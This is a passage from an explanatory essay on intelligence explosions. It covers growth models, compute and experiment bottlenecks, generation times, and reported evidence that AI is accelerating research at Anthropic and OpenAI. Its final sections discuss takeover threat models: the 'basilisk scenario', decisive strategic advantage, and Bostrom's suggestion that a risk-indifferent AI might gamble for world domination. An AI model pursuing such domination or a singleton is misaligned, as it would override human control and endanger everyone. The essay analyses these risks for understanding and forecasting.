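In the standard model, AI becomes cheaper to run, so when *A* doubles, the company gets twice as many researchers of the same quality. Ord points out that this is an "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion", and that nobody has yet properly modelled an intelligence explosion. He thinks the model may still be a lower bound, because an AI could also make its successors smarter and would presumably choose the best mix of lower running costs and greater intelligence.

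Tadepalli gives a reason to doubt this. If only the total amount of research labour matters, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. That is hard to believe, and so is the claim that enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one. A model that lets quantity make up for quality might therefore overestimate the progress that cheaper AI alone can bring.

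Tadepalli separates progress in "capability", the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in "efficiency", how much work a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks. Research needs every kind of task, and extra work on one only partly makes up for too little work on another.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do become the bottleneck. With the value Tadepalli uses for how well tasks can substitute for one another, unlimited AI labour on half of all tasks could raise research output at most about sixfold. With 90% of tasks automated, the limit is about 370-fold. Automating 90 of 100 equal tasks done one after another would give only a tenfold speed-up. The 370-fold limit is much higher because people move to the remaining tasks, and abundant AI work partly makes up for the limited work on them.

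Imagine a company with 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to do the work of 9,000 more. If only the AI's capability improves, the company spreads the same amount of AI labour across more tasks. Even if AI learned to do every task, total research output couldn't exceed ten times what the human researchers could produce alone.

An explosion therefore requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. For efficiency, λ/β must essentially be above 1. For capability, the share of tasks that only people can do must shrink fast enough compared with how fast research gets harder. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion can happen even though AI never automates all research, whereas Forethought's model starts from full automation.

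Tadepalli measures capability by METR's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI has a 50% chance of completing. On METR's software and research tasks, the horizon has doubled every four to seven months. If 40% of research tasks take a person more than a day and 32% take more than two days, then the share of tasks that only people can do falls from 40% to 32% when the horizon rises from one day to two. Tadepalli assumes that each further doubling cuts the share by the same proportion.

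On this basis the return for capability is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22, so the central estimate is well above 1. The return for efficiency is 1.07, as noted above. Tadepalli then ran many simulations, drawing each uncertain input at random from its plausible range. An explosion followed in 49% of them, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

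The 49% depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, and the model leaves out the computing power that companies need for experiments and for training new systems, so the figure isn't a forecast. The simulations do show where better data would help most. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion, while knowing all the other inputs would remove only 24%. Cunningham and colleagues likewise put efficiency growth inside the companies first on their list of data they want the companies to publish.

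The capability estimate may also be less reliable than it looks, because it is based on test tasks. By Naam's reading of OpenAI's figures for real research tasks inside the company, its models could do tasks of about 15 minutes without help 80% of the time for most of 2026, while test results suggested several hours. A constant gap wouldn't matter much to Tadepalli's argument, which depends on how fast the horizon grows. But Naam also notes that the horizon for real research in July was about the same as its average over the first seven months of the year. If that horizon isn't growing, the return for capability is far below 3.45. However, seven months is a short time, and researchers may have given the models harder work as they improved.

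Even when both kinds of progress are fast, acceleration may not last. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will be better at improving some parts of the process than others. Suppose training a model has two stages that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Once that stage needs almost no computing power, training still needs about half as much as before, and this can't fall much further until someone improves the other stage. Other parts can only improve by a limited amount. If software already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, using the chip more fully can at most double its speed.

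The improvements may also be of limited use outside AI research, as Chalmers pointed out. The loop depends mainly on skills that a computer can check, so it could accelerate while other abilities lag behind. In the basilisk scenario, Roko's AI has to understand people, outmanoeuvre its rivals and run the world, as well as design algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. They add that a narrow system might discover a way for AI to learn new things from very few examples while it is working, and the other abilities could then catch up quickly.

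## Would computing power and experiment time set the pace?

An AI company has to test most ideas for improving its models to learn whether they work, and testing takes chips and time. A million AI researchers would have far more ideas than a thousand people, but the company would have no more chips for testing them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments already used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, while the final training of models it released used only 10%.

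Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the sceptic's argument that AI researchers couldn't keep progress very fast just by wasting less of this computing power. On this view, ideas get harder to find, so each new gain takes more experiments than the last. Progress slows down again once the company is using its chips as well as possible.

### A million researchers and the same chips

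Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips for 1,000 experiments a month, then gains a million AI researchers but no more chips for experiments. If every advance takes a fixed amount of thought and a fixed number of experiments, the AI researchers add nothing. Economists call such inputs perfect complements, like left and right shoes. But if the AI researchers can spot bad ideas in advance, or answer three questions with one experiment, their thinking partly substitutes for chips.

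The "elasticity of substitution" measures how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other. It is the percentage by which a cost-conscious company increases its computing power per researcher when researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing power. An elasticity of zero means the two are perfect complements. Above 1, enough extra researchers can make up for any shortage of computing power. Below 1, progress has a maximum speed for a given amount of computing power, however many researchers the company adds.

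The table shows how much faster software would improve with more research labour and the same chips. It uses a standard economic formula and assumes that labour and computing power matter equally at the start.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up with 1,000 times as much labour | Speed-up with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 5 times | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
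| 0.91 | 18 times | 1,024 times |
| 1 | 32 times | no limit |

According to Forethought, economists' estimates for other parts of the economy correspond to elasticities between about 0.45 and 0.87. Epoch AI has used a figure of 0.7 for American manufacturing to argue that a software explosion would end early.

The maximum speed-up also depends heavily on the share of research spending that initially goes to computing power. At an elasticity of 0.83, the maximum falls from 32 to about 8 if that share is two thirds, and rises to 243 if it is one third. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training AI models, which is closer to the case where the maximum is about 8.

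### Two answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research itself. They collected figures for DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023 to 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so they could measure how strongly the companies shifted from people to chips in response.

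One estimate, based on the total computation each company used for research, puts the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power at 2.58. If that is right, labour can easily replace computing power, and a shortage of chips wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion.

But a test on a tiny model may reveal little about a huge one. Whitfill and Wu therefore also estimated the elasticity using the number of full-size experiments each company could run, which they calculated by dividing its research computation by the amount it used to train its models. The result was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would make labour and full-size experiments perfect complements.

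The same purchases can support opposite conclusions about whether computing power can replace researchers. Suppose the price of computation halves while pay stays the same, and new models take ten times as much computation to train. A company with a constant staff buys ten times as much computation for research. Judged by the amount of computation, this is a large response to a halved price, so chips look like an excellent substitute for people. But a full-size experiment now costs five times as much, and the company still runs as many as before, which suggests that it can't do without those experiments.

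Whitfill and Wu had better data for total computation than for full-size experiments. However, if total computation were the right measure, accounting for model size shouldn't have changed the result, yet doing so changed it completely. The estimate for full-size experiments is even less reliable, because Whitfill and Wu had a ratio of research to training computation only for OpenAI in 2024, where it was one to three, and they applied it to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and they admit that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The 90% figure that Cunningham and colleagues cite for the same company and year implies a ratio of nine to one. The two sources may define research differently, but the gap shows how little outsiders know about how AI companies divide their computation.

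The data contain only 27 observations. The results stayed much the same without 2024 or with DeepMind alone, but a different way of calculating the price of computation lowered the higher estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1. At that value, the maximum speed-up would still be about 325 times if both inputs mattered equally at the start. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

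Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is below 1, growth can keep accelerating without limit only if software gets easier to improve as it gets better. In that case, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. At exactly 1, the condition is still stricter than in the standard growth model, because only labour's share of research benefits from the extra researchers. With the earlier values of 0.6 for λ and 0.5 for β, growth accelerates if the elasticity is above 1. If it is exactly 1 and labour's share is a half, λ counts for only 0.3, which is below β, so growth slows down.

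Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could randomly give some research teams more labour and others more computing power. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips or both. But a small trial might not settle much. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is 0.5, doubling labour speeds up research by 33%, and adding more can never do better than double the speed. If the elasticity is 1, doubling labour speeds up research by 41%, and there is no limit. These two results would be hard to tell apart in noisy data, and an explosion would involve thousands of times as much labour, far more than the doubling in a trial.

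### Smaller and better experiments

If a company can predict how a large model will behave from one a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand tests with the computing power one full-size test would need. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models. But this multiplies the number of useful tests only once, and in Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage like that doesn't affect whether an intelligence explosion happens. To affect that, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolation, so that tests on models a millionth of the size eventually became informative too.

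Small tests can also mislead. The transformer improves large models much more than small ones, so a company that tested it only on small models might have underestimated it.

If a company's algorithms become twice as efficient, it can also test twice as many models of a given ability on the same chips. Forethought argues that this undermines the whole objection, because the number of experiments is no longer fixed. But the company will use the same improvement to build a more advanced model, and experiments at that level will need as much computing power as before. The extra tests help only if results from less advanced models still predict what will work in the best ones.

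Forethought's historical argument is better. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips, so the number of full-size experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of four- to fivefold a year for training and 3.3-fold for chips, which would reduce the number of possible experiments by between 18% and 34% a year. If these experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and it apparently hasn't. This is hard to reconcile with an elasticity near zero, but it isn't conclusive because, as Chan and colleagues warn, some of what looks like progress in algorithms may have come from the growth in computing power.

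AI researchers could also choose their experiments more carefully, stop the hopeless ones early and make the code run faster. Forethought mentions a survey in which eight AI researchers were asked how much faster AI would progress if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast. Forethought considers it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, and doubts that the limit is below thirtyfold, which would put the elasticity at about 0.83 or more. These figures are informed guesses, and savings of this kind have a ceiling, as the advantage of intelligence does in Luuk's simulation.

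Some improvements may need few large experiments, such as extra training for an existing model or better software around it. Forethought argues that only one such route has to work. It tentatively estimates a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone could raise effective compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

AIs that do research need chips to run on, and those chips are then unavailable for experiments. Tadepalli's simulations leave out this competition for chips, which probably makes an intelligence explosion look more likely than it is.

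### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Chips limit how many experiments a company can run at once. Each experiment also takes time, and nobody can build on its result until it finishes. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord argues that the usual growth equations leave out this delay by letting every improvement feed back instantly.

These equations can still show whether accelerating growth ever reaches infinity. Suppose the speed at which ability *A* improves depends on its current level, so that d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*). The time needed for a small gain is the size of the gain divided by the speed. Adding up these times gives the total time from the starting level *A*₀ to infinity:

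> total time = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If the total is finite, the model has a singularity, a date at which *A* becomes infinite. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. For *f*(*A*) = *A*², starting from 1, the total is one unit of time. But the total is infinite for

> dA/dt = A · log A

The solution of this equation is *A*₀ raised to the power e^*t*, so the exponent grows exponentially. If *A* starts at 10 and the exponent doubles every year, *A* is 100 after one year, 10,000 after two, 100 million after three and 10 quadrillion after four. A graph of *A* would soon look vertical, but *A* would be finite on every date.

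Growth could follow this equation if AI researchers learned from one another, so that each became more productive in proportion to the logarithm of their number. Ord admits that this would be a narrow case in a model with instant feedback. Slightly more duplication or difficulty would make growth slower than this, while squaring the logarithm would produce a singularity. Once the model includes the delay, however, he expects growth, by default, to accelerate without becoming infinite.

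### Six months, three months, six weeks

Ord introduces the generation time, which is how long one turn of the self-improvement loop takes, from one AI system to the better one it helps build. Ord's example is a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. The sound gets louder in steps because it has to travel back to the microphone each time, and at a distance of 30 metres each step lasts about a tenth of a second.

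If every generation of AI takes six months, ability will still be finite on any given date, even if it squares each time, going from 10 to 100 to 10,000, because only a finite number of generations will have been finished. But if each generation takes half as long as the last, like the doublings in Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation, they take 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on, and infinitely many fit within 12 months. Ability would then become infinite within a year even if each generation added only one point.

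A singularity therefore requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough that the total time stays finite. Suppose each generation takes six months divided by its number, so the first takes 6 months, the second 3, the third 2 and the fourth 1.5. Ten generations then take about 18 months and a hundred take about 31. The total grows without limit as generations are added, so there is no singularity, however much each generation improves on the last.

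The generation time can't keep halving for long in practice. If the first generation takes six months, as the table assumes, the tenth would have to take less than nine hours and the twentieth about 30 seconds. Ord thinks the generation time will almost certainly reach some minimum, and the table assumes that it halves until then. If each generation is twice as capable as the one before, ten generations bring a thousandfold improvement.

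| Shortest possible generation | First ten generations | Next ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| six months | 5 years | 5 years |
| one month | 17.5 months | 10 months |
| one week | 13 months | 10 weeks |
| one day | 12 months | 10 days |
| no minimum | 12 months | under 9 hours |

A minimum generation time of a week or a day makes little difference to the first ten generations, because the first three alone take ten and a half months, but it makes an enormous difference to the next ten. Once the generation time stops falling, doubling every generation is ordinary exponential growth again, though far faster than before. Ord finds this pattern plausible, and thinks ability might level off well below the limits of intelligence.

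This makes early measurements hard to interpret. A measure of AI ability that grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after could continue that pattern indefinitely without a singularity, though many people would expect one. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

A measure can even go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. If a system goes from one mistake an hour to one every ten hours and finally to none, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, but its reliability has only reached 100%. Ord thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat similar. An infinite horizon would mean AI was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task tested, but it might still be poor at learning new skills or having original ideas.

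### Training, testing and deployment

Some self-improvement loops are already very short. An AI system can rewrite its scaffold, the software that guides it through a task, in seconds. Ord contrasts this with better pretraining, which takes months, and a successor to today's chip-printing technology, which could take decades. But short loops cover only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. A system that keeps redesigning its scaffold around the same model will probably run out of improvements soon.

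Several things take time when a company builds a new model:

- AI can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the experiment still has to run. How far this stage can shrink depends mostly on how small a test can be and still give a useful answer.
- Training a leading model can take three months or more. Companies could shorten this with more efficient methods or avoid it by improving an existing model, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.
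- Automated tests are quick, and a company can run many at once. But it may take weeks to find out whether a system stays reliable over weeks of work, and people need time to study the results.
- Deployment inside the company takes almost no time unless the improvement needs new chips.

Governments could also set a minimum. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring outside evaluation before a company uses a new system internally, or limiting how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period.

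Suppose a generation takes six months: three for training, two for experiments and one for testing and deployment. If AI makes everything except training ten times as fast, a generation still takes 3.3 months. If training becomes ten times as fast too, it takes 18 days. Getting below two days requires speeding up every stage a hundredfold, including the ones that involve people. The stages can overlap, since researchers can use better tools while a model is still training, so improvements can arrive more often than once every three months. But researchers can't use a model's new abilities until enough of its training has finished.

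### Days, months or years

Ten generations in three days would leave about seven hours for each, so the AI would have to skip long training runs and learn enough from very short experiments. Nobody has shown that this is possible. It is easier to imagine at the end of a longer takeoff, after AI has spent months shortening the improvement cycle.

A takeoff within months is more plausible, but it depends on partly overcoming both bottlenecks. Chan and colleagues calculated a tenfold speed-up in about 17 months, but their calculation leaves both out. They assumed that the first doubling of software quality takes four and a half months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. The third doubling would then take less time than a three-month training run, and the ninth would take about two weeks. Companies would therefore need much shorter runs, or ways to make large improvements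 between them.

Chan and colleagues also used 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. If both were half as large, the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months.

If full-size experiments are essential, a takeoff would probably take years, because companies would have to wait for more chips however many AI researchers they had. This could still be very fast by historical standards. Ord points out that AI research running at a constant ten times its human-only pace would make a decade's progress every year. A thousandfold increase in research labour would be enough to reach that pace at an elasticity of 0.83, even though computing power would be a bottleneck.

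## What has AI's part in AI research changed so far?

By the autumn of 2026, AI was writing most of the code at Anthropic, and agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working more hours than its people. The effect on the speed of AI progress is far less certain. METR's best guess is that Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, mostly because of AI, but the true figure could be well above or below that.

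### What the companies report

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before the company launched Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic counts only production code that it can trace to Claude. Its leaders have claimed 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code.

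The share of lines written by AI doesn't measure how valuable that code is. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of code with very little value.

In September, Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which rates research tasks on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, nobody is involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. Claude didn't reach level 5 in any area that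 Anthropic measured.

The jump from 1% to 26% may look more sudden than the underlying change. If many tasks were just short of level 4 in February, a modest improvement would have moved them all to that level. Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

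OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work people hand over to the agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. The figure also rises when an agent spends three hours on a one-hour job.

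In their summary of the evidence, Chan and colleagues say OpenAI's systems "routinely" complete tasks that would take staff days, which is stronger than OpenAI's own wording. A person had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range.

Both companies measured themselves, and they have reasons to overstate or understate the results. High figures impress investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. But Anthropic's safety policy also requires the company to respond if AI speeds up its research past a set threshold, which is a reason to keep the figure low.

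### Tests of AI as a researcher

AI does best when the goal is to improve a number. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns against expecting gains that large in real training.

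Anthropic also let a team of AI agents work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A perfect score meant the strong model did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap to that score in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

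*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions with no score to improve. These were the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 worth of model use, additional money for chips and full web access. They had to answer each question and write a paper good enough for the conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any other submission.

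The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of two and one out of six. The agents started with ideas much like the authors' own, then discarded them after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They also had to send drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later, and the agents mostly responded to them by adding caveats.

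Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. But GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, made nearly all the same mistakes when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests. Newer models may do better, and the researchers plan to test some.

Anthropic has some evidence that its models' judgement is improving. It deliberately picked 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had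 made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

OpenAI's chart of real research tasks suggests that agents still need a lot of help. By Naam's reading, the models completed only 86% of tasks without human intervention, even when the tasks would take a person less than 15 minutes. OpenAI reported that success rates generally rose between January and July, while Naam found a flat horizon. These findings can both be true if researchers and agents working together improved but agents working alone did not. An intervention doesn't always mean that the agent was failing, since the researcher may have had a new idea.

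### Why more automation needn't mean faster research

At Anthropic, agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person's instructions, decisions or approval, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. An infinitely fast agent would therefore shorten the session by only about a fifth. People can run several agents at once, so the waiting delays work less than it seems to, but somebody still has to direct the agents and check their work. Setting up and supervising AI grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% the following spring. Anthropic had already noticed that its engineers couldn't review code as fast as Claude wrote it.

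In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much this increased researchers' output. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI didn't help with the other half, a standard economic formula multiplies each researcher's output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. The result hardly changes if coding and other work are somewhat easier or harder to substitute for each other than the formula assumes. Kwa lowered his estimate to about 2.5 because AI probably helps most with the least important code. If AI also uses nearly twice as many lines as a person would for the same job, the figure is around two. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

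Research also depends on computing power, which doesn't increase when researchers become more productive. Kwa uses a rough rule from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the pace of research rises with researchers' productivity to the power of 0.55. The table applies this rule to three estimates for Anthropic.

| Estimate | Researchers' productivity | Implied pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa, from the amount of code, spring 2026 | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
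| Poll of 130 research staff, March 2026 | 4 times | 2.1 times |
| Informal polls about the best internal model, October 2026 | 12 times | 3.9 times |

Under this rule, researchers have to become about 3.5 times as productive for research to go twice as fast. Even then, the loop might fall short of Cunningham and colleagues' 15% threshold.

The second and third rows depend on people's judgement of their own productivity, which can be badly wrong. In a 2025 METR trial, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a staff survey, but METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Controlled trials require programmers to do some tasks without AI, and many now hold back the tasks on which they expect it to help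 most. METR (2026) therefore thinks its more recent measurements probably understate the benefit.

### Has progress sped up?

Researchers can measure how fast the models improve instead of asking staff. *METR Time Horizons* finds that METR's time horizon and Epoch's capabilities index both began rising about twice as fast in early 2024. AI's work on research can't have caused much of that acceleration, because Claude was still writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's code a year later.

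If the self-improvement loop is getting stronger, progress should have sped up again once agents took over the coding. METR's time horizon doesn't clearly show a second speed-up. Anthropic gives horizons of about four minutes for its best model in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that. The horizon grew more than 20-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second. These estimates have wide margins of error, but Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* also found the 12-hour model, Claude Opus 4.6, close to the existing trend.

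The time horizon is no longer a useful measure for the newest models. To measure it, METR needs tasks so long that a model fails about half of them, and its current set has too few of these. METR could establish only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours. The true figure might be 17 hours or 70, so it is impossible to tell whether the trend has steepened as AI's part in research has grown.

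The best evidence for the period since then is METR's assessment of Anthropic from November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on unreleased models. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low. METR settled on an estimate of about two but wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

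Outsiders could easily have missed the acceleration, because Anthropic's public models alone are compatible with a single jump, at Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, as the blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend. The Indian Express reports that three of them finished training between July and October. A new model every month or two would be a short generation time in Ord's sense, but the dates don't show how long each training run took or how much one model helped to build the next.

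METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. If AI accounts for 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9, then AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times what it was. That matches the first row of the table, although Kwa's estimate is for the spring and the agreement may be partly luck. The October polls imply that the pace is nearly four times what it was. Either the polls are far too high or much of AI's effect hasn't yet reached finished models.

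Anthropic's statements have moved towards METR's figure. In April, the company described the acceleration as "well short of" a sustained doubling caused by AI. In its public August risk report, it said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the company had already passed two. In September, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more.

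A 1.7-fold speedup from AI would be consistent with Anthropic's claim that the speedup hadn't reached twofold. But METR thought the public August report understated the acceleration, and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, believes Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. The 1.7 figure also leaves out any help AI was already giving before October 2025.

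METR's doubling could still be an overestimate. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, the kind AI improves at fastest, and Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR warned the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't investigate either possibility properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that publishing it would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

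METR saw no convincing evidence that computing power, experiments, data or a lack of new algorithms would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next twelve months. This counts in favour of a takeoff within months, since the public data on experiments are inconclusive. But METR changed its view during the assessment and said it might be missing some bottlenecks. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this might soon change.

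### Forecasts and expert opinion

In *AI 2027*, the leading AI systems of July 2026 can complete 80% of the coding tasks that take a person about 11 hours. METR estimated three hours for Claude Mythos Preview at the same success rate. Naam, extrapolating from Epoch's index, estimates about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra. So the scenario looks roughly right, or slightly early, on test tasks.

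People who judge the scenario on other evidence reach very different conclusions. According to Naam, forecasters from AI 2040, a related project, say that reality is following *AI 2027* more closely than even they expected. Naam disagrees because OpenAI's agents fall so far short of 11 hours on real research tasks, though he accepts that the two kinds of task aren't the same. METR's doubling leads thezvi to conclude that AI research is several months ahead of the scenario.

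None of this tests the scenario's most important claim, that progress speeds up enormously from March 2027, once AI can do all the coding. A company that has roughly doubled its pace could be on its way to that speed-up, or it could already be getting most of the benefit it will ever get from automated programming.

Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, and 20 called it a "severe and urgent" risk. Twenty-five people can't represent the whole field, and someone who gives an explosion a one-in-ten chance could still agree with both statements.

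## Would one AI outrun all the others?

The basilisk scenario requires one AI to come out of the takeoff without rivals. A fast takeoff makes this easier but doesn't guarantee it, because several companies' AIs could take off within weeks of each other. Whether the first could shut out the rest depends on how far ahead it starts and how easily the other companies can copy it.

### Decisive strategic advantage

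Bostrom calls a large enough lead a "decisive strategic advantage". *Superintelligence 7*, KatjaGrace's (2014) summary for the LessWrong reading group, defines this as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A project with such an advantage could use it to create a singleton, but might choose not to.

Readers in the group argued about whether the United States had such an advantage in 1945, when no other country had atomic bombs. One thought it could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory and most of its industry to Germany. In any case, the United States didn't try. Bostrom thought an AI would be more likely than a group of people to use such an advantage, partly because people avoid large risks. A government would probably refuse a gamble with even odds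 of world domination and destruction, but an AI indifferent to risk might accept it.

In Bostrom's historical examples of technology races, the leader was a few months to a few years ahead of the next project. That lead would be decisive if a takeoff lasted days, but if it lasted about a year, two projects could be accelerating at the same time. Bostrom argued that the second could still be far behind when the first reached superintelligence.

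### A rival four months behind

Suppose two companies follow exactly the same path, one of them four months later. If capability doubles every four months, the leader is always twice as capable as its rival. If the leader's doublings shorten to two weeks and stay that short for four months, nearly nine of them fit into the same delay, and the leader ends up about 400 times as capable. With a steady doubling time, the rule is

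> leader's advantage = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

| Leader's doubling time | Advantage over a rival four months behind | Advantage over a rival seven weeks behind |
|---|---|---|
| four months | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| two months | 4 times | 1.7 times |
| one month | 16 times | 3 times |
| two weeks | about 400 times | 11 times |
| one week | about 170,000 times | 128 times |

The delay is the same in every row, but the amount of progress made in that time grows. For this reason, Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading AI and a rival a few months behind, and make a winner-takes-all outcome more likely.

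Most importantly, the example assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader. If the rival stole the leader's latest system and got it running in two weeks, it would be only two weeks behind, and the leader's advantage would drop from 400 times to two, as long as the rival had enough chips. A rival could also speed up legally, by hiring the leader's staff or using its products for research. The example also treats capability as a single quantity, but a company that is 400 times better at designing algorithms may not be 400 times better at winning a war.

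The advantage may also be temporary. Suppose each company reaches a limit after ten two-week doublings, and ignore the slower progress before takeoff. The leader's advantage peaks at about 400 times in the eighteenth week, just as the rival's takeoff begins, and disappears by the thirty-eighth. The leader is at least ten times as capable as its rival for about 24 weeks, and would have to shut the rival out during that time. Ord points out that intelligence explosions may not all end at the same level. If the leader's design had a higher limit, the rival couldn't catch up just by finishing its own takeoff.

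### How large an advantage is enough?

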